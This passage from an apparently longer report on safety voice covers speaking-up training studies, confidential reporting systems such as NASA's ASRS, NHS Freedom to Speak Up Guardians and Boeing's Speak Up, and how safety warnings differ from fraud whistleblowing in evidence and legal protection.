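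The participants also differed in experience. Residents are still forming their habits, while the Boston anesthesiologists had been practicing for some time. Raemer and colleagues concluded that speaking-up behavior is deeply rooted and hard to change through education alone. Their participants most often named uncertainty about the issue as a hurdle. Someone who doubts that the treatment is wrong gains little from learning how to object to it, so a script may work better in trials where the error is obvious.

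The Alberta debriefings support this. Students who had seemed oblivious to the doctor's breaches of sterile technique insisted afterward that they had not noticed them, although nearly all could explain why the actions were wrong. Some had been looking straight at the doctor. The researchers suggest inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in one task fail to see something unexpected in plain view. But saying they had not noticed was also less embarrassing than admitting they had not dared to speak up. If they really had not noticed, assertiveness training would not have helped.

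The largest difference in the trial was between the two institutes, which the researchers had not planned to compare. At one, 19 of 20 students challenged the anesthetist successfully, compared with 18 of 30 at the other (*p* = 0.006). Six months later the figures were 10 of 12 and 9 of 22. The researchers asked around and learned that an instructor at the first institute promoted speaking up and had students practice it from the start of the program, while nobody at the second did. This is a plausible explanation for the difference, although with only two schools there could be many others. It also fits the finding that only three of the 34 students used any part of the CUS script at six months.

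### Fewer deaths after surgery

The best-known evidence that team training saves lives comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American military veterans. Its program taught surgical staff to challenge each other when they saw a risk, and to hold checklist-guided briefings before operations and debriefings afterward. Neily and colleagues (2010) compared 74 hospitals that had taken part with 34 that had not yet. Deaths fell from 17 to 14 per 1,000 operations in the trained hospitals, or 18 percent, and from 15 to 14 in the others, or 7 percent. Hospitals that had been in the program longer had larger reductions.

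The hospitals were not assigned to training at random, and the trained ones started with a higher death rate. Both groups ended at the same rate, as might happen if hospitals with unusually bad figures simply drifted back toward the average. The link with time in the program makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

It is even harder to show that speaking up in particular reduced deaths. A briefing can save a patient without anyone challenging a superior, for example when someone remembers the antibiotics or notices that equipment is missing. To separate these effects, researchers would have to record whether staff raised more concerns and whether surgeons acted on them. The death rates are reasonable evidence that the whole package works, including its checklists and follow-up coaching, but weak evidence that teaching people to speak up does.

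*Interventions promoting employee "speaking-up" within healthcare workplaces* (Jones, Blake and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar result from a program to change the culture of ten American hospitals. Culture improved substantially in six, where staff said they were not afraid to speak up, and death rates fell further in those six than in the other four. All ten had the same program, so other differences between the hospitals must have affected how much their culture improved, and those differences could also have contributed to the larger fall in death rates.

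### What the courses measure

Jones and colleagues reviewed 34 studies, most of them inconclusive. Most measured opinions or behavior in a classroom or simulator, and few looked at speaking up in clinical practice. One course taught interns to speak up to senior doctors, but the test of their behavior assessed how they broke bad news to patients and relatives. It found no effect, as might be expected when the test didn't measure the skill taught.

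Hospital records can mislead as well. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe two training programs. Researchers reported fewer near misses and serious events after one, and more concerns about unprofessional conduct after the other. Both groups of researchers counted their result as a success. But as in Edmondson's study of medication errors, a lower count may only mean less reporting. The first program's result would be more convincing with evidence that staff had not become less willing to report.

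Training tends to raise people's stated confidence in speaking up more easily with peers than with superiors. After a course in South Korea, medical students felt more able to speak up about a colleague's error, but their confidence in doing so about a senior doctor's error stayed low. A multi-center trial in Switzerland, summarized in *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections Among Operating Room Team Members*, compared simulation with video training for 85 operating room staff. Neither significantly improved psychological safety. The simulation group reported more willingness to speak up, but they may only have felt better prepared to face colleagues who were as unwelcoming as before.

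### Training the listener

The programs that Jones and colleagues reviewed often failed because of the people in charge. In one project, 25 medical practices set up meetings where staff could raise problems safely. In seven of them, a physician or office manager kept control of the agenda or shut down criticism, and staff gave up. In terms of the decision rule, the meetings were supposed to lower *C*, the personal cost of speaking, but the leaders kept *p*, the chance of being heeded, close to zero.

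Leaders can also make matters worse by inviting concerns and then neglecting them. In a program called Executive WalkRounds, senior managers visit wards to hear about safety problems. One hospital evaluation covering six years reported that managers had resolved 96 percent of the issues staff raised, and that 73 percent had not come up through any other channel. Elsewhere, staff felt that executives did not respect their concerns, and the visits damaged the safety culture. At one British site, the visits turned into inspections. When staff speak up during a visit and see nothing happen, their view of *p* changes in a way that a later course will have trouble reversing.

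Programs that involve senior staff have had some success. Sayre and colleagues showed nurses videos in which senior staff said they expected and supported speaking up. The nurses then discussed the obstacles and made plans to act. Their scores for speaking up improved, while a control group's did not. An American medical school took a broader approach to the mistreatment of students. It set out how everyone, including faculty, should behave and promised to respond promptly to anonymous reports. Reports of public humiliation fell considerably, although students still feared reprisals. Both programs combined several measures, so their results don't show how much the involvement of senior staff contributed.

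Johns Hopkins Medicine went further in dealing with disruptive doctors. It trained leaders to encourage concerns and to tolerate no retaliation, as Dixon-Woods and colleagues describe in *Improving Employee Voice About Transgressive or Disruptive Behavior* (2018). Many department directors admitted that they were uncomfortable confronting particular individuals. The hospital commissioned a course on difficult conversations, with a 30-minute online module and a two-hour simulation. A director who can't confront a surgeon can do little for a nurse who has reported one, so people in the middle of a hierarchy may need to learn both to listen and to speak.

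Researchers have only recently begun to study the listener closely. *The influence of professional identity on how the receiver receives and responds* (2023) found that listeners' reactions depended on who was speaking, how they spoke, the listener's own professional identity and who else was present. A nurse and a doctor could therefore use the same CUS sentence and get different responses. *Identification of the barriers and enablers for receiving a speaking up message* (2023) argues for training both speakers and listeners to treat a warning as the start of a conversation in which they share responsibility for resolving the concern.

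Current evidence suggests that teaching people to speak up can work in a simulator, especially with trainees and an obvious error, but it gives little reason to expect lasting protection where seniors don't listen. Training listeners could plausibly help, and the idea fits the explanations for why programs failed, but most of those explanations were proposed after the results were known. Researchers could test the idea directly by randomly assigning wards to train juniors, seniors, both or neither. They could then record conversations on the wards and use *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* to code whether seniors acted on a warning, asked about it or brushed it aside.

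## Reporting systems: what confidential channels record and miss

Regulators, hospitals and manufacturers have set up confidential channels where people can report a hazard if they can't get through to a superior or don't dare to try. These channels collect a great many concerns, but the number of reports is a poor guide to how much danger there is or how many people stay silent.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

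In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later the crew of TWA 514 misunderstood the same clearance at the same place and hit the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that no system existed for passing such a warning between airlines.

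The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting program the following year. But the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licenses, and it recognized that people would be reluctant to confide in it, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the American pilots' association AOPA. It therefore paid NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Anyone can use it, including flight attendants, mechanics and controllers.

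The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what it promises in return. It will not ask NASA for reports or use them to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it may still record the violation, but it will not fine or suspend a person who reported it to NASA, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unqualified
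- the FAA has not found that person in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System does not keep reports of crimes or accidents confidential. NASA forwards them to the authorities with the names included. A separate program governs penalties for air traffic controllers.

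Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen every report within five working days and may phone the reporter with questions. They then return the strip, stamped with the date as proof of filing. They also remove anything else that could identify people and eventually destroy the original report. Selected reports go into a public database, and a monthly newsletter prints excerpts.

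If a report describes a hazard that needs fixing, NASA alerts whoever has the authority to fix it, without naming anyone. One alert in 2023 concerned two FAA charts that showed the same holding pattern, the loop aircraft fly while waiting, turning in different directions. The FAA said it would correct the charts.

NASA says it generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846, of which 69 percent came from pilots and only 3 percent from mechanics, and it issued 36 alerts. Most reports lead to no alert, but they can still reveal a pattern. NASA says reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans nonessential conversation during critical parts of a flight. Analysts can't study every report closely, and InvestigateWest reported in an older article that they fully processed only about 20 percent.

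### Why pilots report their own mistakes

People have a reason not to report their own errors, because a report is evidence against them. ASRS changes this incentive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot accidentally flies at the wrong altitude, the usual penalty is a 30-day suspension, and the FAA has a 5 percent chance of finding out on its own.

- If the pilot confesses to the FAA and it applies the usual penalty, the cost is 30 days.
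- If the pilot tells nobody, the expected cost is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 days.
- If the pilot reports to NASA and meets the conditions, the expected cost is zero.

In the decision rule, the personal harm from speaking, *C*, is less than the personal harm from staying silent, so even a pilot who cares nothing about other people's safety should file a report. This probably explains many of the reports the system receives. It may also skew them toward mistakes that could lead to someone losing a license and away from hazards that are nobody's fault.

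The waiver offers less protection to people who knowingly break the rules. A mechanic whose whole shift skips an inspection step can report it confidentially, but the FAA could still penalize the mechanic if it found out another way, because the violation is deliberate. Such habits are typical of normalization of deviance, and an outsider would particularly want to hear about them.

ASRS also can't help with a hazard as it unfolds. Five working days is quick enough to correct a chart and would have left time to warn TWA's pilots in 1974, but the first officer of Air Florida Flight 90 had only seconds. NASA does not verify reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online* page, and it has no authority to stop a flight or order a repair. A first officer who says nothing in the cockpit can warn other crews afterward only if the flight lands safely.

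### Freedom to Speak Up Guardians

The English system grew out of a scandal at Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust, where many patients received appalling care between 2005 and 2009. Some went without water or lay in soiled sheets. Robert Francis, a lawyer, chaired the public inquiry, which reported in 2013 that the trust's board had not listened sufficiently to patients or staff. The government then asked him to review how the NHS treated staff who raised concerns. In *Freedom to Speak Up* (2015), he recommended that every trust appoint someone to whom staff could take a concern, with an independent national officer to support the system.

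The National Guardian's Office opened in 2016, and by 2026 there were more than 1,500 Freedom to Speak Up Guardians in hospitals, hospices and other health organizations. Staff can go to a guardian about anything that gets in the way of good care, particularly if other routes have failed. The office's *Annual Report* (2026) says that guardians help get a timely response and make sure the person who raised the concern hears back. Guardians do not run the ward or decide what to change on it.

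Guardians handled 37,770 cases between April 2025 and March 2026, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026). This was slightly below the previous year's record of 38,158 but more than five times the 7,087 in 2017/18.

| | 2017/18 | 2022/23 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 7,087 | 25,209 | 37,770 |
| Raised anonymously | 17.7% | 9.4% | 12.4% |
| Involving perceived detriment | 5.1% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
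| Involving patient safety or quality | 32.0% | 19.4% | 17.5% |

"Detriment" means that people believed they had suffered for speaking up. The Independent gives examples from an earlier year, such as colleagues shunning them or managers giving them bad shifts. The 1,104 such cases in 2025/26 do not measure how often NHS staff suffer retaliation, because those most afraid of it may never approach a guardian, and some people may suffer it only after their case is closed.

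Most cases have little to do with the kind of hazard that killed Elaine Bromiley. About 41 percent involved inappropriate attitudes or behavior, and a similar share involved workers' own safety or wellbeing. These categories can overlap, and rude colleagues can endanger patients, as the experiment with the impatient surgeon suggested. But guardians mostly deal with problems that last for weeks or months, and a nurse watching a failed intubation has no time to find one.

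Guardians also ask people whether they would speak up again. In 2025/26, 75.9 percent of those who gave feedback said yes, down from 85.3 percent in 2019/20. Few said no in either year, and most of the change was a rise in the share who didn't know, from 6.5 to 14.3 percent. The new recording system that the Office introduced in April 2025 may account for some of the latest rise, and only about a quarter of cases had feedback. But the share who said yes began to fall before the new system, and the decline fits the fall in staff's confidence that their organizations will act.

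The National Guardian's Office closed on 30 June 2026. In a government-commissioned review, Penny Dash had argued that the guardians were well established, so the organizations employing them could take over most of the work. The guardians remain. NHS England, which oversees the health service, now provides their training, guidance and national data, as it explains in *The future of Freedom to Speak Up*. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, checks the arrangements in NHS trusts.

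During the consultation, some people worried that guardians would be reluctant to take a difficult case to NHS England because it also has regulatory powers. Health Service Journal (2026) reported that experts had warned of a "chilling effect" on staff. NHS England says it will keep its confidential support for guardians suitably separate from its formal role in handling whistleblowing cases. The FAA faced a similar conflict of interest in 1975 and dealt with it by having another agency collect safety reports.

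### Boeing's Speak Up system

After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Congress ordered an expert review of safety management at companies that approve parts of their own aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf. The reviewers examined Boeing through more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and 4,000 pages of documents. Their findings appeared in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The review began in 2023 and did not investigate the January 2024 accident in which a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a 737.

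Boeing set up Speak Up, a confidential channel for safety and quality concerns, in 2019. The panel found that employees did not understand which of the company's reporting systems to use or when. Many distrusted Speak Up's promise of anonymity and preferred to tell their managers. Boeing did not consistently tell people what happened to their reports.

At Boeing, managers who decided employees' pay, promotions and discipline could also be assigned to investigate safety reports, including reports from their own part of the company. Some employees hesitated to report for fear of retaliation. Boeing had reorganized the staff who carry out approvals for the FAA to make them more independent, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate against them through pay or furlough rankings.

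Telling a manager is the most direct way to raise a safety concern, and a good manager can fix a problem faster than a reporting system can. But the panel could not verify whether anyone systematically recorded and resolved these concerns. If a manager brushed one aside, there might be no record of it. The panel recommended that Boeing log and track concerns that employees raise informally and create a more independent process for investigations.

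The reviewers' evidence came mostly from interviews, so it can't show what share of Boeing's staff were afraid. They also noticed that Boeing promoted three behaviors, "Seek, Speak & Listen", but focused almost entirely on speaking. In a dispute that became public soon afterward, an engineers' union said that two members had been reluctant to use Speak Up because they feared their supervisors would not listen (Fortune, 2024). Boeing said its investigators had found no evidence of retaliation.

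The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations. Boeing (2025) reports that people who use Speak Up now get status updates and a private dashboard for following their reports. These changes address one of the panel's criticisms, but they do not show that managers handle the reports any better.

Outside reviewers have been more critical. In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Boeing's safety management system had been inadequate in the two years before the blowout and had not proactively identified risks (*Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*). The board recommended that another independent panel review the safety culture of Boeing's airliner business. In 2026 the German aviation site airliners.de reported that the US transportation department's inspector general was examining how the FAA supervises Boeing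 and other manufacturers (*US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*).

Most of the public evidence about Speak Up since 2024 comes from Boeing itself. Boeing's *Culture change continues to gain momentum* (2026) reports that 79 percent of employees were proud to work there, up 12 percentage points from the previous survey. This is weak evidence about reporting, because someone can be proud of a company and still be afraid to contradict a supervisor.

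### Protection and feedback

The three channels differ in how far the person receiving a report is from the reporter's boss and in how much the reporter hears afterward.

| | ASRS | Freedom to Speak Up Guardians | Boeing's Speak Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | NASA | A guardian, usually appointed by the reporter's own organization | Boeing |
| Protection | NASA removes names, and the FAA waives some penalties | Confidential support, but no immunity from discipline | Confidential or anonymous reporting, and a company ban on retaliation |
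| Does the reporter learn the outcome? | Only a receipt, unless the case appears in an alert or newsletter | Guardians are supposed to make sure of it | Inconsistently in 2024; Boeing has since added status updates |

ASRS offers the strongest protection, but that protection prevents it from telling reporters what their reports changed. Once NASA has returned the strip and destroyed the original, it can't tell the pilot who reported a chart error that the FAA corrected it. Pilots apparently tolerate this, perhaps because they get the waiver whether or not anyone acts on the report. Nurses and factory workers get no such reward, so their main reason to report again is seeing something change.

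A guardian or a company can follow up with the reporter, but both depend on the organization that may have caused the problem. Boeing's dashboard could in principle combine anonymity with feedback, but a report about a fault that only three people could have seen may identify its author even without a name. NASA can remove identifying details because it looks for lessons that apply to many airlines, whereas a company usually needs those details to find the faulty part.

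### More reports, more danger?

Suppose a factory's confidential channel receives 100 reports one year and 300 the next. The invented figures below show three situations that would produce this increase.

| | Concerns staff had | Told only a manager | Used the channel | Told nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 500 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Second year, if danger tripled | 1,500 | 600 | 300 | 600 |
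| Second year, if silent staff began to trust the channel | 500 | 200 | 300 | 0 |
| Second year, if staff stopped telling managers | 500 | 0 | 300 | 200 |

Only the third row is clearly good news. In the last row, 200 concerns remain hidden and the others may now take longer to reach someone who can act. As with Edmondson's medication errors, the number of reports does not show which case has occurred.

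As an independent check, inspectors who have not read the reports could examine a random sample of the factory's work. If they find 50 defects that staff must have noticed, and ten of those were reported through the channel, then staff are reporting about a fifth of what they see. If a second check a year later finds that 30 out of 50 were reported, staff are using the channel more. If the figure is still ten, the rise in reports probably reflects a rise in defects. To tell whether staff had previously kept silent or told their managers, the factory would also need a record of what managers heard. The panel found that Boeing lacked such a record.

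At Boeing, for example, a vice president quoted in Fortune (2024) said that reports had "exploded" after the blowout, with as many in January and February 2024 as in all of 2023, "which is what we want". Boeing later reported a 220 percent increase for all of 2024. If 2023's total is set at 100, then 2024's was 320, with about 100 in the first two months and 220 in the other ten. The monthly average therefore rose from about 8 in 2023 to about 50 in January and February 2024, then fell to about 22 for the rest of the year.

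The factories can't have become six times as dangerous within weeks, so most of the initial jump must have come from a change in reporting. By 2025, reports had risen to nearly four times the 2023 level, and Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) attributes this longer rise to growing trust. That is possible, but managers were also urging people to use Speak Up, the accident had made everyone more alert, and some staff may have started using the system instead of telling their managers.

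A fall in reports can be just as ambiguous. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which collects safety reports from charter operators, received 210 in January 2025 and 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that winter weather had raised the January figure, that safety had improved, or that fewer people were taking part. The aviation news service AIN (2025) suggested that lower participation could be the more likely explanation because ASRS reports had stayed high. But ASRS reports come largely from airline crews, and may follow a different seasonal pattern.

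Sometimes the number of reports falls because people have less to report on. ASRS intake fell by 39 percent in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and had nearly recovered by 2023. Reports per flight would be a fairer measure, but it still would not allow a comparison with the 1970s, when NASA received about 400 reports a month, because people can now file online and airlines can forward reports from their internal systems.

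The share of reports made anonymously is also an uncertain guide to trust. In *Highest numbers of speaking up cases raised with Freedom to Speak Up* (2023), the National Guardian's Office took a falling share as a sign of growing confidence. The share has since risen from 9.4 to 12.4 percent, which by the same reasoning would mean that confidence has declined. But some anonymous reports may come from people who would previously have said nothing. If 1,000 such people came forward in a year, the anonymous share would rise even though fewer people were staying silent.

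Future guardian figures will be even harder to compare because, for 2026/27, NHS England is collecting national data only from NHS trusts and the boards that plan local services. Organizations other than trusts accounted for 4,161 cases in 2025/26, so the national total could fall by as much as 11 percent even if staff raise as many concerns as before.

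## How speaking up about safety differs from reporting fraud

Whistleblowing is when a member of an organization tells someone who can act on it about conduct they believe is illegal, immoral or illegitimate. Reporting fraud is the standard example. Someone who warns of a hazard may think only that a colleague is mistaken. This difference affects how much evidence the speaker needs, whether the law protects them and what counts as a good response.

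### Two cases compared

In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, who ran internal audit at the American telephone company WorldCom, and her team discovered that the company had made its profits look much larger by recording ordinary running costs as long-term investments. She took the evidence to the board's audit committee. Days later WorldCom announced about $3.8 billion of false entries, and its finance chief eventually pleaded guilty to fraud. Roger Boisjoly's warning the night before the Challenger launch differed from Cooper's report in almost every respect.

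| | Cooper at WorldCom | Boisjoly at Thiokol |
|---|---|---|
| When did the harm happen? | It was already in the accounts | It would happen at the next day's launch, if at all |
| What did the other side intend? | The finance chief knew the entries were false | The managers may have sincerely thought the launch safe |
| What was the evidence? | Accounting entries with nothing to justify them | Photographs, a few tests and a judgment about cold rubber |
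| Did anyone break a rule? | Yes, accounting rules | No launch rule set a minimum temperature for the O-rings |
| Who had to hear it? | Someone above the finance chief | The managers deciding on the launch |
| How long did the speaker have? | About a month | One evening |

Clinicians can reasonably disagree about what counts as safe, whereas a court can in principle decide whether fraud happened. Fraud can still be hard to identify and harder to prove, as Blenkinsopp, Snowden and colleagues (2019) noted in *Whistleblowing over patient safety and care quality*, a review of 55 studies from health care.

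People who report misconduct have more time to act than people who speak up about safety, but the difference is smaller than it looks because most report quickly. According to the Office of Internal Audit and Ethics' *Reporting of Observed Misconduct* (2022), 70 percent reported it within a week and another 15 percent within a month, though these percentages probably leave out people who never reported. A week is still long enough to copy documents and consult a lawyer, which a first officer on a takeoff roll can't do.

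Fraud reports and safety concerns differ even less in who receives them. *NBES 2013* (2014), from the Ethics Resource Center, an American nonprofit, surveyed 6,420 private-sector workers about misconduct of all kinds. Of those who reported what they saw, 92 percent first told someone inside the company, and only 20 percent ever told anyone outside it. Most people who report wrongdoing therefore start with a boss, as a worried nurse or engineer would. The difference is whether they can go around the person responsible. Cooper's team could establish the fraud without the finance chief's agreement, but a first officer who wants the aircraft to turn must either persuade the captain or take over the controls.

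### Being right without proof

When investigators confirm a fraud, the false entries prove that the person who reported it was right. Managers who act on a safety concern usually see only the delay it caused, with no proof that the concern was justified. If NASA had listened to Boisjoly and waited for a warmer day to launch Challenger, nobody would have known whether the cold would have destroyed it.

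Suppose an engineer objects to ten decisions over a career, and each decision has an independent 10 percent chance of ending in disaster. The chance that at least one of them would have done so is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

If an engineer raises ten safety objections and managers heed them all, the engineer has probably prevented a disaster, but the only visible result is ten delays. The engineer's good judgment would become obvious only if managers overruled an objection and something then failed.

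Overruled warnings usually damage the speaker's credibility instead. Suppose a manager thinks a new engineer is equally likely to be careful or jumpy. Ignoring a careful engineer's warning leads to an accident 20 percent of the time, and ignoring a jumpy one's does so 2 percent of the time. The manager overrules five warnings and nothing happens. The chance of that is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 for a careful engineer and 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90 for a jumpy one, so the manager's estimate that the engineer is careful should fall from 50 percent to

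0.33 / (0.33 + 0.90) ≈ 0.27

The manager has reasoned correctly, yet one in three careful engineers would end up in this position without having made a mistake. These numbers are invented, and how much credibility real engineers lose this way is unknown.

Safety warnings and fraud reports also need different standards of proof. A finding of fraud can end someone's career, so investigators reasonably ask whether the allegation is true. A safety warning can deserve action even if disaster is unlikely, as it may have been before the Challenger launch. A misconduct investigator would have had to conclude that the evidence did not substantiate Boisjoly's claim that the launch would end in disaster. An organization that sends safety concerns to its fraud investigators may therefore close good warnings without acting on them.

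### Anonymity and disagreement

Anonymity suits a report that someone else can check. An auditor who receives a tip that a supplier's invoices are false knows where to look and does not need to know who sent it. Boisjoly, by contrast, had to answer an objection about damage on a warm flight. He could not have done that through an anonymous note, and his managers would have had less reason to trust the expertise of an unnamed author.

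People who use hotlines to report safety concerns often want anonymity. Safecall, a company that runs such hotlines, says in its *Whistleblowing Benchmark Report* that 67 percent of health and safety reports are anonymous. That share is far higher than among the cases that England's Freedom to Speak Up Guardians handle, but people who choose a hotline may be more frightened. Many workplace hazards, such as a blocked fire exit, also need no expert argument, because an inspector can go and look. Anonymity is least useful for technical concerns that are disputed.

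Treating a disagreement as an accusation also does harm. Blenkinsopp and colleagues report interviews in which both nurses who had blown the whistle and the people they had reported described bullying and damaged working relationships, and bystanders suffered too. If a nurse can question a surgeon's plan only by filing a complaint, she risks these harms over what may be an honest mistake, and they may have to operate together the next morning.

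### Do people report safety problems less?

The most direct comparison of types of concern is *Does Type of Wrongdoing Affect the Whistle-Blowing Process?* (Near, Rehg and colleagues, 2004), which surveyed employees of a large American military base. Those who had seen safety problems, stealing, waste or discrimination were significantly less likely to report it than those who had seen mismanagement, sexual harassment or unspecified legal violations.

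The Ethics Resource Center's survey suggests the opposite. The percentages below are the share of people who saw each type of misconduct and reported it.

| | 2011 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing | 69% | 64% |
| Substandard goods or services | 63% | 57% |
| Health or safety violations | 59% | 56% |
| Environmental violations | 61% | 49% |
| Falsified expense reports | 66% | 48% |
| Falsified financial reporting | 62% | 45% |
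| Gifts or kickbacks from suppliers | 52% | 36% |

In 2013 safety violations were the fifth most reported of 28 types of misconduct, 11 percentage points ahead of falsified financial reporting. About 640 people in the sample had seen a safety violation and about 190 had seen falsified financial reporting, which gives the gap a margin of error of roughly eight points, so it is probably real for that year. But in 2011 financial misconduct was three points ahead, a difference too small to mean much.

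The survey's 2013 reporting rate for safety, 56 percent, should be compared with the rates for other single types of misconduct. Comparing it with the overall rate of 63 percent makes safety look under-reported, but the overall rate was higher than the rate for every type except stealing. This could happen if someone who saw three kinds of misconduct and reported only one counted as a reporter overall.

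The survey later became the Global Business Ethics Survey, run by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI). ECI's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2018) drew on responses from 5,101 American workers and listed the five types of misconduct with the highest reporting rates. All five were at 70 percent or above, including bribes and kickbacks at 76 percent and failed specifications at 73. Safety violations were not on the list, so they were presumably once again reported at a lower rate than financial misconduct.

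It is hard to believe that employees became twice as willing to report kickbacks in four years. The 2013 survey combined telephone and online answers, while the later one was online only and its category covered giving bribes as well as accepting them. If such changes can shift the reporting rate for one type of misconduct by 40 points, they could easily also affect whether safety problems or fraud appear to be reported more often. More recent editions do not settle which is reported more. ECI's 2023 edition of *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace*, which surveyed 75,495 employees in 42 countries, found that 72 percent of those who saw misconduct reported it, but this figure combines 26 types. In the United States, ECI (2025) found that people who saw misconduct had become less likely to report it than in 2020.

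So the surveys do not show that people consistently report safety problems more or less often than fraud. They also cover only some safety concerns. The Ethics Resource Center asked about "violations of health or safety regulations", which leaves out hazards that break no rule, so Boisjoly's concern about the cold might not have counted.

People may report some types of wrongdoing more than others partly because they have better evidence of them. Miceli and Near surveyed nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organizations for *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (1985). People were more likely to report wrongdoing if it was serious and if they had convincing evidence. At the military base, the quality of the evidence varied with the type of wrongdoing. In *Type of wrongdoing and whistle-blowing* (2011), a study of management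 accountants, type affected both how serious people thought the issue was and whether they reported it. Researchers could test whether type matters apart from seriousness and evidence by using vignettes, like those Schwappach and Gehring gave to oncology staff, to describe a fraud and a hazard that are equally serious and equally well documented.

A low chance of being heeded, *p* in the decision rule, seems to keep witnesses of fraud quiet as well as people who see a hazard. At the military base, the main reason people gave for not reporting was that they thought nothing could be done. Twenty years later, Ethisphere's *2024 Ethical Culture Report* (2024), by a company that advises businesses on ethics, found that 48 percent of employees who had kept quiet about misconduct doubted that anyone would correct it. The same share feared retaliation.

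### Protection for lawful dangers

The law treats the two acts less equally. Many protections, and nearly all rewards, depend on somebody having broken a rule.

| Law | Whom it covers | What the concern must be about | Does it pay a reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act (US) | People who sue over fraud on the government's behalf | False claims for federal money | Usually 15–30% of what the government recovers |
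| Dodd-Frank Act (US) | People who report to the securities regulator | Violations of securities law | 10–30% of penalties, if these exceed $1 million |
| AIR21 (US) | Airline and aircraft industry workers | Violations of federal aviation safety rules | No |
| Federal railroad safety law (US) | Railroad workers | Violations, or a hazardous condition | No |
| Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Federal employees | Violations, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | No |
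| Labor Code § 1102.5 (California) | Public and private employees | Violations of any law or regulation | No |
| Employment Rights Act 1996 (UK) | Workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, or danger to anyone's health or safety | No |

Suppose a mechanic thinks that airlines inspect a part too rarely and that it will crack between inspections. The FAA has approved the interval, so the airline is following the rules. Under AIR21, passed in 2000 and extended to aircraft manufacturers after the 737 MAX crashes, the mechanic's protection depends on reporting a violation or an alleged one. A good lawyer may find a general duty the airline has neglected, but the mechanic has to decide whether to speak before knowing whether that argument will work. A railroad worker with the same worry about a train part needs only to report a hazardous condition in good faith.

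British law comes closest to covering safety voice itself. It protects a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show that someone's health or safety is in danger, or is likely to be. The disclosure doesn't have to involve a broken rule, and the worker can make it to the employer. A worker punished for speaking up can win compensation from an employment tribunal, but the compensation comes after the damage and does not make anyone listen to the original concern.

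Bullock and Arnold (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, explain that California's Labor Code § 1102.5 covers nearly every employee in the state but protects only reports of lawbreaking. Other laws protect complaints about workers' own safety, but an engineer who warns of a danger to the public that breaks no law may have no protection. California has since narrowed this gap for some employees of AI companies through SB 53.

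Bullock and Arnold also argue against the compromise of protecting people who report a danger only if it violates the company's own policies, because companies could then reduce their exposure by writing weaker policies. The laws that cover lawful dangers base protection on how serious and likely the danger is, which avoids this problem but requires a judge to assess a probability.

Rewards fit safety concerns even less well. Someone who reports a company for cheating the government can receive a share of the money recovered, but if an engineer persuades a manager to scrap a faulty design, there is no penalty to share, so the most useful warnings go unrewarded. The car industry is a partial exception. In 2021 the American road safety regulator paid more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported safety defects. But the money came from penalties that Hyundai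 and Kia had paid for recalling cars too late, so he would have received nothing if they had acted promptly on his warnings.

Money may matter less than these sums suggest. In the Ethics Resource Center's survey, 14 percent of people who reported misconduct outside their company gave a possible reward as a reason, making it the least common of ten reasons, though people may be reluctant to admit to that motive. In the same group, 39 percent said that keeping quiet could harm people or the environment, so for many of them an outside report was partly a safety warning.

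### When a concern becomes an accusation

One could object that this distinction is too sharp, because a safety concern becomes a report of wrongdoing as soon as somebody hides the danger. The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-known example. The aircraft had software called MCAS that could push its nose down without the pilots' input, and it relied on a single sensor at a time. In both 737 MAX crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly.

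In a December 2015 email, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. This was an ordinary design question that mattered whether or not anyone was dishonest. About a year later, one of Boeing's technical pilots learned that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the FAA had understood. He and a colleague did not correct the FAA group that decided what training pilots would need, and references to MCAS stayed out of the manuals. In January 2021, the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that the two pilots had deceived the FAA and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines.

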